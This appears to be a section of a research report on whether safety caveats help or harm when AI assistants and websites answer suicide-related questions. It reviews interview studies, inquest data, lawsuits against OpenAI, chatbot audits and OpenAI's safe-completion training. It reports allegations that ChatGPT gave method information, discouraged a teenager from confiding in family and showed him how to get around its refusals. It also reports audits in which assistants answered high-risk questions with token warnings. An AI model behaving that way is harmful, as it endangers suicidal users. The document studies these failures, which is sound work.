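For *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (2018), Biddle, Derges and colleagues interviewed two groups in Britain between 2014 and 2016. The first was 13 people in their early twenties from a long-running study of the general population, three of whom had attempted suicide. The second was 20 patients, aged 19 to 51, whom two hospitals had treated after self-harm. All but one of the patients had attempted suicide.

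| | Young people in the community | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | To make sense of their feelings and find others who shared them | To research methods (three quarters of the group) |
| How they searched | With broad terms, following links wherever they led | With increasingly specific terms |
| What they read | Almost anything that came up | Increasingly, factual and scientific content |
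| Attitude to help | About three quarters had looked for it | Most avoided it when their suicidal thoughts were intense |

The groups differed in age and history, but suicidal intent seems to explain much of the contrast. Patients recalled browsing casually in milder periods, and one of the young people, during an episode when she was set on dying, searched much as the patients did.

As their suicidal intent rose, patients came to distrust what other users wrote. They turned to factual sources, including medical information written for different readers, and checked sources against each other. Some avoided personal accounts because the emotion in them made suicide feel "too real" and might weaken their resolve.

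This is a problem for caveats that state a medical danger, because they are accurate, unemotional and written by people who don't want to encourage anyone, which is what these patients were looking for. The authority that makes such a warning credible to a careful reader also makes the fact in it more useful to someone planning an attempt.

The cross-checking also weakens the argument that repeating a fact does no harm if it is already online. In the earlier model, *a* is the share of at-risk people who would find the detail anyway. But a person may find a claim on a forum, doubt it, and act only after a better source confirms it. An assistant that repeats the claim in a warning can provide that confirmation, and so contribute to the harm, even though the person had already seen the claim.

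Information about danger also deterred some patients from methods that looked risky or unpleasant, although the interviews don't show whether these patients gave up the attempt or only changed the method.

A larger survey suggests that careful research of this kind precedes only a minority of attempts. *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour* (Marzano, Katsampa and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 1,398 people who had considered suicide, 712 of whom had attempted it. When people explained why they had thought about a particular method, 26% mentioned its effectiveness and 23% its accessibility. For actual attempts, the figures were 12% and 44%. About 10% said they had used a method after exposure to it through people they knew or the media.

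Fear of surviving, possibly with injuries, had put 58 people off a method, and nine had dropped a method after researching it. The questions were open-ended, so people mentioned only what came to mind, and all these figures are probably too low. Neither study includes people who researched a method and died.

### Whom a referral reaches

Only one of Biddle's hospital patients had deliberately searched for help with suicidal thoughts, and that person had neither attempted suicide nor researched methods. Many of the others said they blocked out pop-ups and links to support when they were in crisis, because they had made a decision and saw help as interference.

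Some web pages looked like lists of methods but contained pleas not to go ahead. One of the young people opened such a page, thought it was kind, put the phone down and went to sleep. A hospital patient who found one was annoyed and wanted facts and statistics instead.

The model treats *c*, the share of harmful acts that a caveat prevents, as a single number. If these accounts are typical, *c* falls as intent rises, and an average over all readers can mislead. Suppose that, of ten harmful acts, determined readers would commit eight and ambivalent readers two. Determined readers ignore the caveat, but it prevents one of the ambivalent readers' acts. Then *c* is only 0.1, even though the caveat prevents half of the ambivalent readers' harmful acts. The caveat might still look successful, because ambivalent readers may be far more numerous and many would say it had helped them. The effect of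 leaving out the detail does not depend on the reader's willingness to accept help.

The evidence for this pattern comes from 33 interviews. Clinicians decided which patients to invite, and 20 of the 65 they invited took part. All participants had used the internet in connection with suicide or self-harm, which most people who harm themselves may not do. Biddle and colleagues cite a survey of adults at an emergency department in which 9% reported such use in connection with the episode that brought them there.

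### Safety messages heard as claims about lethality

Mackenzie, Marsh and colleagues (2025) studied people who had considered or attempted suicide at one kind of public site. They interviewed 34 people, surveyed 269, and read 254 online posts and their comments. Participants said that messages at these sites often unintentionally conveyed that the method was highly lethal. They complained about both explicit announcements of a death and ordinary safety messages. One interviewee had not been thinking of an attempt there until a routine safety announcement set off the impulse. This person said the announcement had conveyed a meaning "quite the opposite to its literal intent".

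This account is an unusually clear example of a caveat introducing the hazard it warns against, but it is one person's recollection. Many people hear such announcements, and some would have an accident without them. Operators may be able to reduce both risks by keeping the instruction and dropping the vivid reason for it. One interviewee similarly suggested emphasising the support available rather than the danger.

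Respondents disagreed about signs that give a helpline number. Of the 159 who answered a question about what the operators could do, 25 suggested such signs. Of the 119 who said what could make things worse, six named signs and three named a lack of them. One objected that a sign "gives people the idea". Others thought signs would help someone in the early stages but come too late in a crisis, which agrees with Biddle's interviews. These are counts of volunteers' opinions, so they don't show whether signs prevent more deaths than they cause.

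Some participants wanted messages that would correct the belief that every attempt is fatal, or describe the effect on staff and witnesses. Of 179 people who explained what had stopped them, 76 mentioned that effect. A caveat about it would address motive and may well deter some people. But telling people that a method is less effective than they think still gives them information about effectiveness, and could prompt a determined reader to look for another method. Participants also warned that someone might go elsewhere.

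### Records of young people who died

Inquest records cover people who can no longer be interviewed. Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, examined official investigations into 544 of the 595 deaths by suicide among people aged 10 to 19 in the United Kingdom from 2014 to 2016. In 128 cases (24%), the records mentioned an online experience related to suicide, such as searching for methods, posting about suicidal thoughts or being bullied.

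Sixty-eight of the young people had searched for information about methods. Of these, 21 died by a method they had searched for and 12 by a different one. For the other 35, the records noted a search but not which method it concerned. The share who died by a method they had searched for could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 35 did, to 82%, if all did.

Even a match between the search and the method of death is weak evidence that the search made a difference. Ten of the 21 died by a very common method, which many young people who had never searched for it also used. Of the 12 whose method differed from their search, eight had previously harmed themselves by the method that killed them, so past experience may have mattered more than anything they read.

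The records probably also miss many searches. In 352 cases, they contained nothing about suicide-related online experience, and the researchers had to assume there was none. In others, nobody had examined the young person's devices, or someone had recently deleted the history. Rodway and colleagues had no comparison group of living young people, some of whom will have made the same searches and survived. They also did not collect information on helpful material the young people had seen, so nobody can tell from these cases how often a warning or a helpline number accompanied what they read.

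### Asking about searches before a death

A clinician could find out about a patient's suicide-related searches while there is still time to act. For *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* (2024), Bojanić, Kenworthy and colleagues interviewed 12 clinicians in English mental health services. None routinely asked patients about this internet use. Some said the question was not part of their training or the standard assessment, and some were afraid that asking would give patients ideas. Most would have welcomed a standard question.

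The fear resembles the older one about asking whether someone is suicidal, which reviews of the research have not supported. Those reviews did not cover questions about online searches, so they offer only indirect reassurance. But patients often volunteered that they had researched a method when asked why they had chosen it, so clinicians could learn this without naming a method or mentioning the internet.

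The clinicians thought that this kind of research tends to come between suicidal thoughts and firm intent, which makes it both a warning sign and a chance to intervene. A search engine that reacts only to obvious phrases may miss that chance. Bojanić and colleagues cite an American study in which Google displayed a crisis line less often when a search about suicide also named a drug. People who make these more specific searches may be in greater danger.

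### Conversations that reached court

Conversations with AI assistants leave transcripts, which can contain a referral to help within a few lines of harmful content. Transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory, but the public mostly sees the passages that lawyers choose to quote.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 sued the company that August. They allege that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that he seek help but also gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that it indicated how he could get around its refusals. If it did, the refusal worked like a warning that conveys the harmful information, because explaining the exceptions to a refusal shows the user what to claim.

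OpenAI replied in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that ChatGPT had told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyers rejected this account.

In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's own rules. The family alleges the same combination of crisis referrals and harmful answers, but the post is not an admission about this conversation.

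On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, over the objection of the teenager's father. It also paused the lawsuits until a judge could be assigned to oversee them all, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The order contains no finding about what ChatGPT wrote or whether it contributed to anyone's death.

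Both sides can accept that the assistant made the referrals, but they compare the conversation with different alternatives. When the company counts the referrals, it implicitly compares the conversation with one that had none. When the family objects to the rest of the conversation, they compare it with one in which the assistant gave no harmful help. Even a hundred referrals would show that the system had detected the danger many times, but not that the referrals had reduced it. The death does not prove that they had no effect either, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

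The plaintiffs in the later, coordinated lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

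Eight American states also sued that month. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Their examples of harm include conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly promoted violence or suicide, assisted with it, or failed to discourage it. The states also allege that some of the safeguards are easy to get around. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

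In another case, the family of a man who killed his mother and himself alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge let their lawsuit continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that a separate state court suit over the same deaths should end this one. The judge rejected that argument without ruling on the chatbot's role.

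Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, defending a suit over a mass shooting in Florida, argues it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him. That defence is harder to make when a user has stated an intention to die. A record of many referrals may make it harder still, because the referrals OpenAI cites as evidence of care are also evidence that its system had detected a risk.

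A verdict for the families might still reveal little about caveats, because a jury could accept their claims about the product's design without deciding whether any particular warning offset any particular piece of information. In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, lawyers for several plaintiffs concentrate on that design. They argue that the product's memory for intimate details, human-like manner, tendency to agree with users and way of prolonging conversations made people dependent on it. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a similar claim by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

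### From single cases to numbers of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, which uses the company's own figures, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.15% would be more than a million people a week.

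The company warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure. For example, if its method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. The method could also miss people who hide their intentions, as some of Biddle's patients might have done. The figure covers a single week, so the share of users who show such signs at some point in a year is probably higher.

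Even a precise figure would be a count of people who show signs of risk, not of people the assistant harmed. Suppose ChatGPT has 700 million users and they die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. That would be 70,000 deaths a year even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have talked to it about suicide shortly before they died, and a few of their families would find the conversations. There could therefore be a dozen or even a hundred lawsuits whether the assistant causes many deaths, causes few, or prevents more than it causes.

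A transcript can show what was said in the conversation. If it shows that someone asked for a detail, received it alongside a referral and then used it, there is a pathway from the answer to the act, and the danger is more than theoretical. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know what became of other people who had similar conversations. They would also need a comparison with people who received the referral without the detail, because some of those who died might have found the detail elsewhere. Lawsuits can't supply either group, since someone who read a referral, closed the conversation and called a friend has no reason to sue.

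## Tests of AI assistants on dangerous questions

In an audit, researchers write risky messages, send them to one or more assistants and classify every reply. This lets them estimate how often an assistant gives dangerous detail and how often it adds a caveat. Lawsuits are less suited to this because they mostly concern conversations that ended badly.

### Suicide questions rated by clinicians

The best-known audit is by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues. They wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to rate how risky each one was, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). In October 2024, they sent each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini (a version of ChatGPT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They coded the 9,000 replies as direct or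 indirect. For example, a reply to the question of which American state has the highest suicide rate was direct if it named the state and indirect if it declined to give statistics.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies and considers this study the most robust of those comparing chatbots with clinicians' judgement. None of the three assistants directly answered any question the clinicians had rated very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the replies hardly followed the ratings. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

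ChatGPT and Claude also answered some questions about which means of suicide are most lethal. But ChatGPT was reluctant to answer some harmless questions directly, including one about online resources for people with suicidal thoughts. Gemini rarely answered any question directly.

The 9,000 replies are weaker evidence than they seem because they answer only 30 questions, an average of six for each of the five levels of risk. Changing a single question could move a level's percentage by about 17 points. Repeating a question shows how consistent an assistant is but can miss rare failures. If an assistant gave a dangerous reply to a question once in 1,000 times, 100 repeats would miss it about nine times in ten. All three models are also old now.

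Direct answers received the same code in the audit whether or not they ended with a helpline number. The audit is therefore evidence about when assistants answer, but not about how often their answers include a warning.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test using three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed and suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The group's researchers wrote 20 prompts for each, used them in conversations with ChatGPT, and then sent all 60 to the same model, GPT-4o, 20 times each through the API. They counted a reply as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, and separately recorded whether it contained a warning. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful.

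Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful reply. Those 36 prompts received 720 replies, 89% of them harmful, so the overall rate of 53% depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. The prompts ranged from a request for a month-long starvation diet to a question about which foods relieve stress. In the conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply, but there the researchers could also follow up on what ChatGPT had said.

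Many of these replies included warnings. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans. The Center labelled harm and warnings separately, so a harmful reply still counted as harmful if it included a warning.

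The group later sent 120 prompts to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that 63 of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's, although OpenAI had introduced safe completions with GPT-5. GPT-5 often put warnings right next to the risky content, which the Center considered a token gesture. It also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

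The difference in harmful replies is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous, because GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% in the first test to 43% in the second, a change as large as the gap between the two models. The difference in invitations to continue is far too large to be due to chance. Invitations matter because they give a user who ignores the warning an easy next step. However, Center for Countering Digital Hate researchers found that only some of GPT-4o's invitations encouraged further harmful behaviour.

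### After the user refuses help

Almost every assistant now gives a referral when someone mentions suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the user declines it. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

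The chatbots gave a referral in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, and continued through an average of only 0.01 refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten. In all five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions tested, the newer one stopped sooner.

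The number of referrals is an incomplete measure of a chatbot's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the most referrals of the 17, but after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna, which also kept repeating the referral, asked in 90.7%. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that dropped the referral early also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, the opposite of what suicide-prevention training teaches. The training also teaches people to ask what is stopping someone from seeking help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help did so.

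Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They couldn't determine this from their script, because the simulated user always sent another message. Some of the patients interviewed in Britain saw offers of help during a crisis as interference. A real person in that state might close the conversation after the third referral, though someone more ambivalent might accept a fourth. The simulated users also never asked for a method, so the audit didn't test caveats attached to the harmful content that makes them controversial.

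### How common caveats are

When AI assistants give ordinary mental-health advice, they usually recommend seeing a professional but rarely include a disclaimer, so how common caveats are depends on whether the recommendation counts as one. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 fictional cases, such as a person with depression or insomnia. They wrote each case as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the person affected, and followed it with one of five questions. Each model answered every combination three times, which produced 35,055 replies. A language model coded 85% of the replies as recommending a professional and 11% as including a disclaimer, such as a statement that the chatbot was not a doctor.

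Models recommended a professional in 95% of replies when the asker appeared to be a patient or relative, compared with 66% when the asker appeared to be a clinician. The use of disclaimers depended more on the model than on the asker. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, a Chinese model, did so in 91%.

The 85% figure is less certain than the 11% figure because people disagreed about what counts as a recommendation to consult someone. In a hand-coded sample, pairs of coders agreed on 77% of replies, only modestly better than chance when most replies contain such advice. The coders found such advice in 74% of replies, and the language model found it in 85%.

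Neither count includes warnings about a particular treatment, which may be the most useful kind. For example, 541 replies mentioned certain anti-anxiety medicines, and all but two warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that other treatments should come first. The models also gave less operational detail to the people who received more caveats. When they mentioned certain medicines for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 replies to clinicians but in 4 of 82 replies to patients and relatives. A simple comparison of answers with and without caveats would therefore be misleading, because the two sets also differ in detail.

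In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025. They sent 500 medical questions to 17 models, three times each. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to advise, so a reply that only told the user to consult a doctor counted as having no disclaimer.

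The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also varied widely between models from the same year. The 2024 average was 7.5%, but one Gemini model reached 57.2%. The paper's second finding, that disclaimers on medical images fell to 1.05% by 2025, conflicts with its other figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, added disclaimers to at least 26% of its replies about each type of image, which would put the average for the four at about 10%.

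Among OpenAI's models, the 2026 audit agrees with the earlier decline in disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 4% to 24% of replies, depending on who seemed to be asking, while the company's newest models in the audit did so in at most 1%. The audit's 11% figure does not mean that disclaimers have returned, because all its cases concerned mental health, the subject on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had used disclaimers most, and some of the models with high rates come from companies that Sharma and colleagues did not test.

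Sharma and colleagues want every medical reply to carry a disclaimer. That might help when the reply is wrong, though labels on a flattering chatbot lowered trust slightly without reliably changing its influence. It is hard to see how a disclaimer would help with a dangerous question. "I am not a doctor" warns the user that the answer may be wrong, but a correct answer about a lethal quantity could endanger a suicidal person.

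### Two rules, two rankings

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much of a medicine is dangerous. One reply gives the quantity, along with a warning and a referral to help. Another declines to answer and includes neither caveat. If a grader awards one point for a warning and another for a referral, the first reply scores higher. The ranking reverses if the grader ignores caveats and fails any reply that contains operational detail, such as the quantity.

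| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Please don't do this. More than Q of X can kill. If you are thinking of hurting yourself, call a helpline." | "I can't give an amount for X." |
| Score for caveats | 2 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 |
| Score for content | Fail | Pass |

A third reply that withheld the amount and gave the helpline would pass under both rules, and one that gave only the amount would fail under both. The rules give different results for reply A because it is a cautioned answer. A test can therefore be quite reliable in general and still depend on an arbitrary choice of rule for cautioned answers. The audit of messages that justify abuse showed that this choice can change an assistant's failure rate severalfold.

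Some tests combine the two rules in a single grade. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) and *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) grade replies to people in crisis on similar scales from 1 to 5. For self-harm, *TrustMH-Bench* puts information about methods in the lowest grade, and acknowledging the crisis and suggesting professional help near the top. Reply A does some of both. Under a strict reading of the scale it gets a 1, because it includes information about methods. But a judge that weighs the reply as a whole might grade it higher, and nobody could tell from the grade alone which reading the judge had used. In *Between Help and Harm*, the judge is a language model.

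Company tests can be hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on OpenAI's own tests for disallowed content, where higher scores are better. The score rose from 0.805 to 0.890 for self-harm instructions, and from 0.874 to 0.933 for replies to people who say they intend to harm themselves. A single score does not show whether the newer version gave less detail, added better warnings or did both. The score for mental health rose much more, from 0.273 to 0.926, on a test that OpenAI did not yet have when it released the August version. When a company develops a test and a model at about the same time, the score may improve more than the model's general behaviour does.

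Separate scores avoid this problem. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots. A reply fails its overreliance criterion if it gives guidance without appropriate disclaimers and referrals to professionals. A reply fails its dual-use criterion if it contains information someone could act on to cause harm, such as step-by-step instructions for an illegal act. Reply A would pass on overreliance but fail on dual use.

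On average, 14.3% of replies failed on overreliance and 4.6% on dual use. Questions that called for advice or judgement led to many more overreliance failures than factual ones (21.3% compared with 7.3%), but only slightly more dual-use failures (5.2% compared with 4.0%). Missing caveats and dangerous content are evidently different problems, and a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

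Even two separate averages don't show how often the same reply fails on both measures. With these figures, anywhere from none to all of the dangerous replies could have lacked a proper disclaimer. To count the harmful replies that include a caveat, researchers need to sort replies into four groups by whether each contains harmful detail and whether it contains a caveat. Ceron and colleagues have released the models' replies, so others could do this.

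The dual-use figure also needs some caution because another language model did the grading. Across all criteria combined, in a sample that people had also graded, the model was right about 87% of the failures it reported and found 75% of the failures people had found. Grading mistakes matter more when failures are rare, since a few false alarms among thousands of harmless replies can make up much of a figure like 4.6%.

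The table shows what each audit recorded about replies.

| Audit | Harmful content | Caveats |
|---|---|---|
| McBain's study | Only whether the reply was direct | Not part of the coding |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful or not | Warning present or not |
| Nepal and colleagues | Not scored | Referrals, and how long they continued |
| Flathers and colleagues | No general score for harm | Advice to see a professional, and disclaimers |
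| Sharma and colleagues | Not scored | Disclaimers only |
| Ceron and colleagues | Information someone could use to cause harm | Missing disclaimers and referrals |

The content rule seems the better default for dangerous questions, because the people most likely to misuse a quantity may also be the most likely to skip the warning. Flathers and colleagues reasoned similarly about replies that recommended a treatment for one purpose and discouraged it for another. In their main analysis, they did not count such a treatment as advised against, because a user who skims the reply might notice only the recommendation.

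A grader who checks only for harmful content would give full marks to an assistant that refused everything. Such an assistant would not tell a parent which warning signs to look for, or a suicidal person where to find help. In McBain's audit, Gemini seldom answered any question about suicide directly, so it had little chance of giving a dangerous answer. A useful test therefore also needs harmless questions and a separate score for whether the reply gave the help the person needed.

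### Grades and readers

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports a check of VERA-MH, a test that uses simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide. Clinicians who graded the same conversations agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.77, where researchers usually consider 0.70 acceptable. A language model using the same criteria mostly agreed with them. This is good evidence that different graders will apply the test in the same way, but it doesn't show whether people who talk to a high-scoring chatbot are less likely to attempt suicide.

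Referrals may help less than their place in these tests implies. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide went on to call. They also cite findings that programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. An assistant could therefore give a referral in every conversation while few users acted on it.

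The few user studies that Elbarbary and colleagues found do not fill the gap. In a survey of 1,006 students who used a companion chatbot, 3% reported that it stopped their suicidal thoughts. These students had chosen to use the chatbot, and nobody compared them with similar students who had not. In a small randomised trial, a chatbot designed for emergency departments led to better care, but it was a clinical tool, and the trial did not test warnings attached to dangerous answers.

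Companies could test the wording of some safety messages without putting anyone at greater risk. If an assistant already gives a helpline to everyone who mentions suicide, the company could vary the message's wording at random and compare how many users tap the number or later say they contacted someone. This would measure what users did after reading the message, but not the effect of operational detail.

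## How developers and lawmakers set limits on cautioned answers

The choice between scoring an answer's caveats and scoring its content matters even more in training than in testing, because a model learns to give the kind of answer that scores highest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI scored answers to dangerous questions when it trained GPT-5.

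### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI trained earlier models, including o3, either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same specifications for setting off fireworks from a distance. The model supplied the figures when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The figures were equally dangerous both times, so a user who was refused could rephrase the request.

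Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI shows a model a request together with the written safety policy for that type of request. The model reasons about the policy and picks one of three kinds of response:

- **Direct answer**, if the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion**, if the policy restricts the topic without forbidding it. The model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail.
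- **Refusal with redirection**, if it can't safely help even in part. The model briefly explains why and offers alternatives.

A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a reward for each. One grading model scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a clear or severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and borderline cases fall in between. Another scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's wider interests with good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores, *r* = *h* · *s*.

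Some invented scores show what this encourages.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail with a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General answer with alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The same answer plus slightly risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Yuan and colleagues count warnings and explanations of risk as indirect help, so a caveat can raise *h*. But the first answer still scores zero, because its *h* is multiplied by zero. For severe violations, OpenAI's method therefore follows the content rule, under which a harmful answer fails with or without a warning.

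The last row is less reassuring, because extra detail raises the overall score whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger proportion than it lowers safety. Here, helpfulness rises by 29%, so the detail raises the overall score unless the safety score falls below about 0.78. A harsher formula would reverse the result. If OpenAI squared the safety score, for example, the last answer would score only 0.58.

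A warning might even make the slightly risky answer score higher than the general one. Suppose the risky answer would score 0.8 for helpfulness without a warning, and so earn a reward of 0.64, less than the general answer. If adding a warning raises its helpfulness to 0.9, the reward becomes 0.72, which gives the model a reason to include the risky detail. This may rarely happen in practice, since an answer that already does what the user asked may get little extra credit for indirect help. The graders may also give very low safety scores to any operational detail. Yuan and colleagues did not publish the scores, so it is hard to know how much mild leakage the method rewards.

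### Did it make answers safer?

To test the method, OpenAI took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, collected four answers to each prompt from each model, and had another model grade them. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

GPT-5 also differed from o3 in its design, training data and general ability, any of which could have made it safer. The researchers therefore trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal acts.

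Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' judgement | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Small model, refusal training | Small model, safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.46 | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

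The average safety rating rose by 0.13 from o3 to GPT-5, but by only 0.06 in the controlled comparison. Perhaps half of GPT-5's improvement therefore came from something other than safe-completion training. The training may also work better on stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suspect.

These ratings are better evidence than the automatic grades, because OpenAI had trained its models to satisfy the same kind of policy that the automatic safety grader applied. The automatic helpfulness grades also favor politer refusals. On their scale from 1 to 4, a flat refusal scores 1, a response with safety education scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. Safe-completion training raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point, but replacing flat refusals with politer ones almost guarantees a higher score.

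GPT-5 and o3 were also tested on 620 biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so it gave fewer seriously harmful ones. In the controlled comparison, the two small models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version was more helpful, by about half a point, and its failures tended to be milder.

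The prompts in these tests covered illegal acts, sexual content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm. Assuming that the results carry over to self-harm would be risky, because a person asking about suicide may be the one in danger, and a single fact may be all they lack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's audit, which did include self-harm, found no improvement in GPT-5.

### Meaningful facilitation

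A safety score depends on the policy used to judge answers, and OpenAI changed both its training and its policy on wrongdoing. Its models used to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. The new test is whether an answer amounts to "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Steps, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all count.

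For example, if someone asks for the most effective strategies that car thieves use, the model may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods. This answers a slightly different question. The overview gives a thief very little because the methods are already well known and it leaves out the ranking by effectiveness that would help a thief choose among them.

In the earlier model, *a* is the share of people who would have found the information anyway, so an answer lowers the barrier only for the remaining 1 − *a*. "Commonly known" is a reasonable shorthand for a high *a*. But an experienced thief and a curious teenager know different things, and the policy doesn't specify whose barrier counts. For dangerous acts that unskilled people attempt, the barrier that counts should probably be that of the least informed person asking.

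General answers can also be unsafe. A broad overview of a simple method, or just its name, may convey nearly everything about it. The grader in Uppaal and colleagues' study rated many high-level answers unsafe.

The one exception is that the model should politely refuse to give otherwise permitted information when a user clearly states a wish to cause harm. This gives people a reason to hide their intentions, but that matters little if the permitted information really is harmless. It would be a mistake to politely refuse and end the conversation when someone says they want to die, and OpenAI has a separate rule for that case.

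### Changes since 2025

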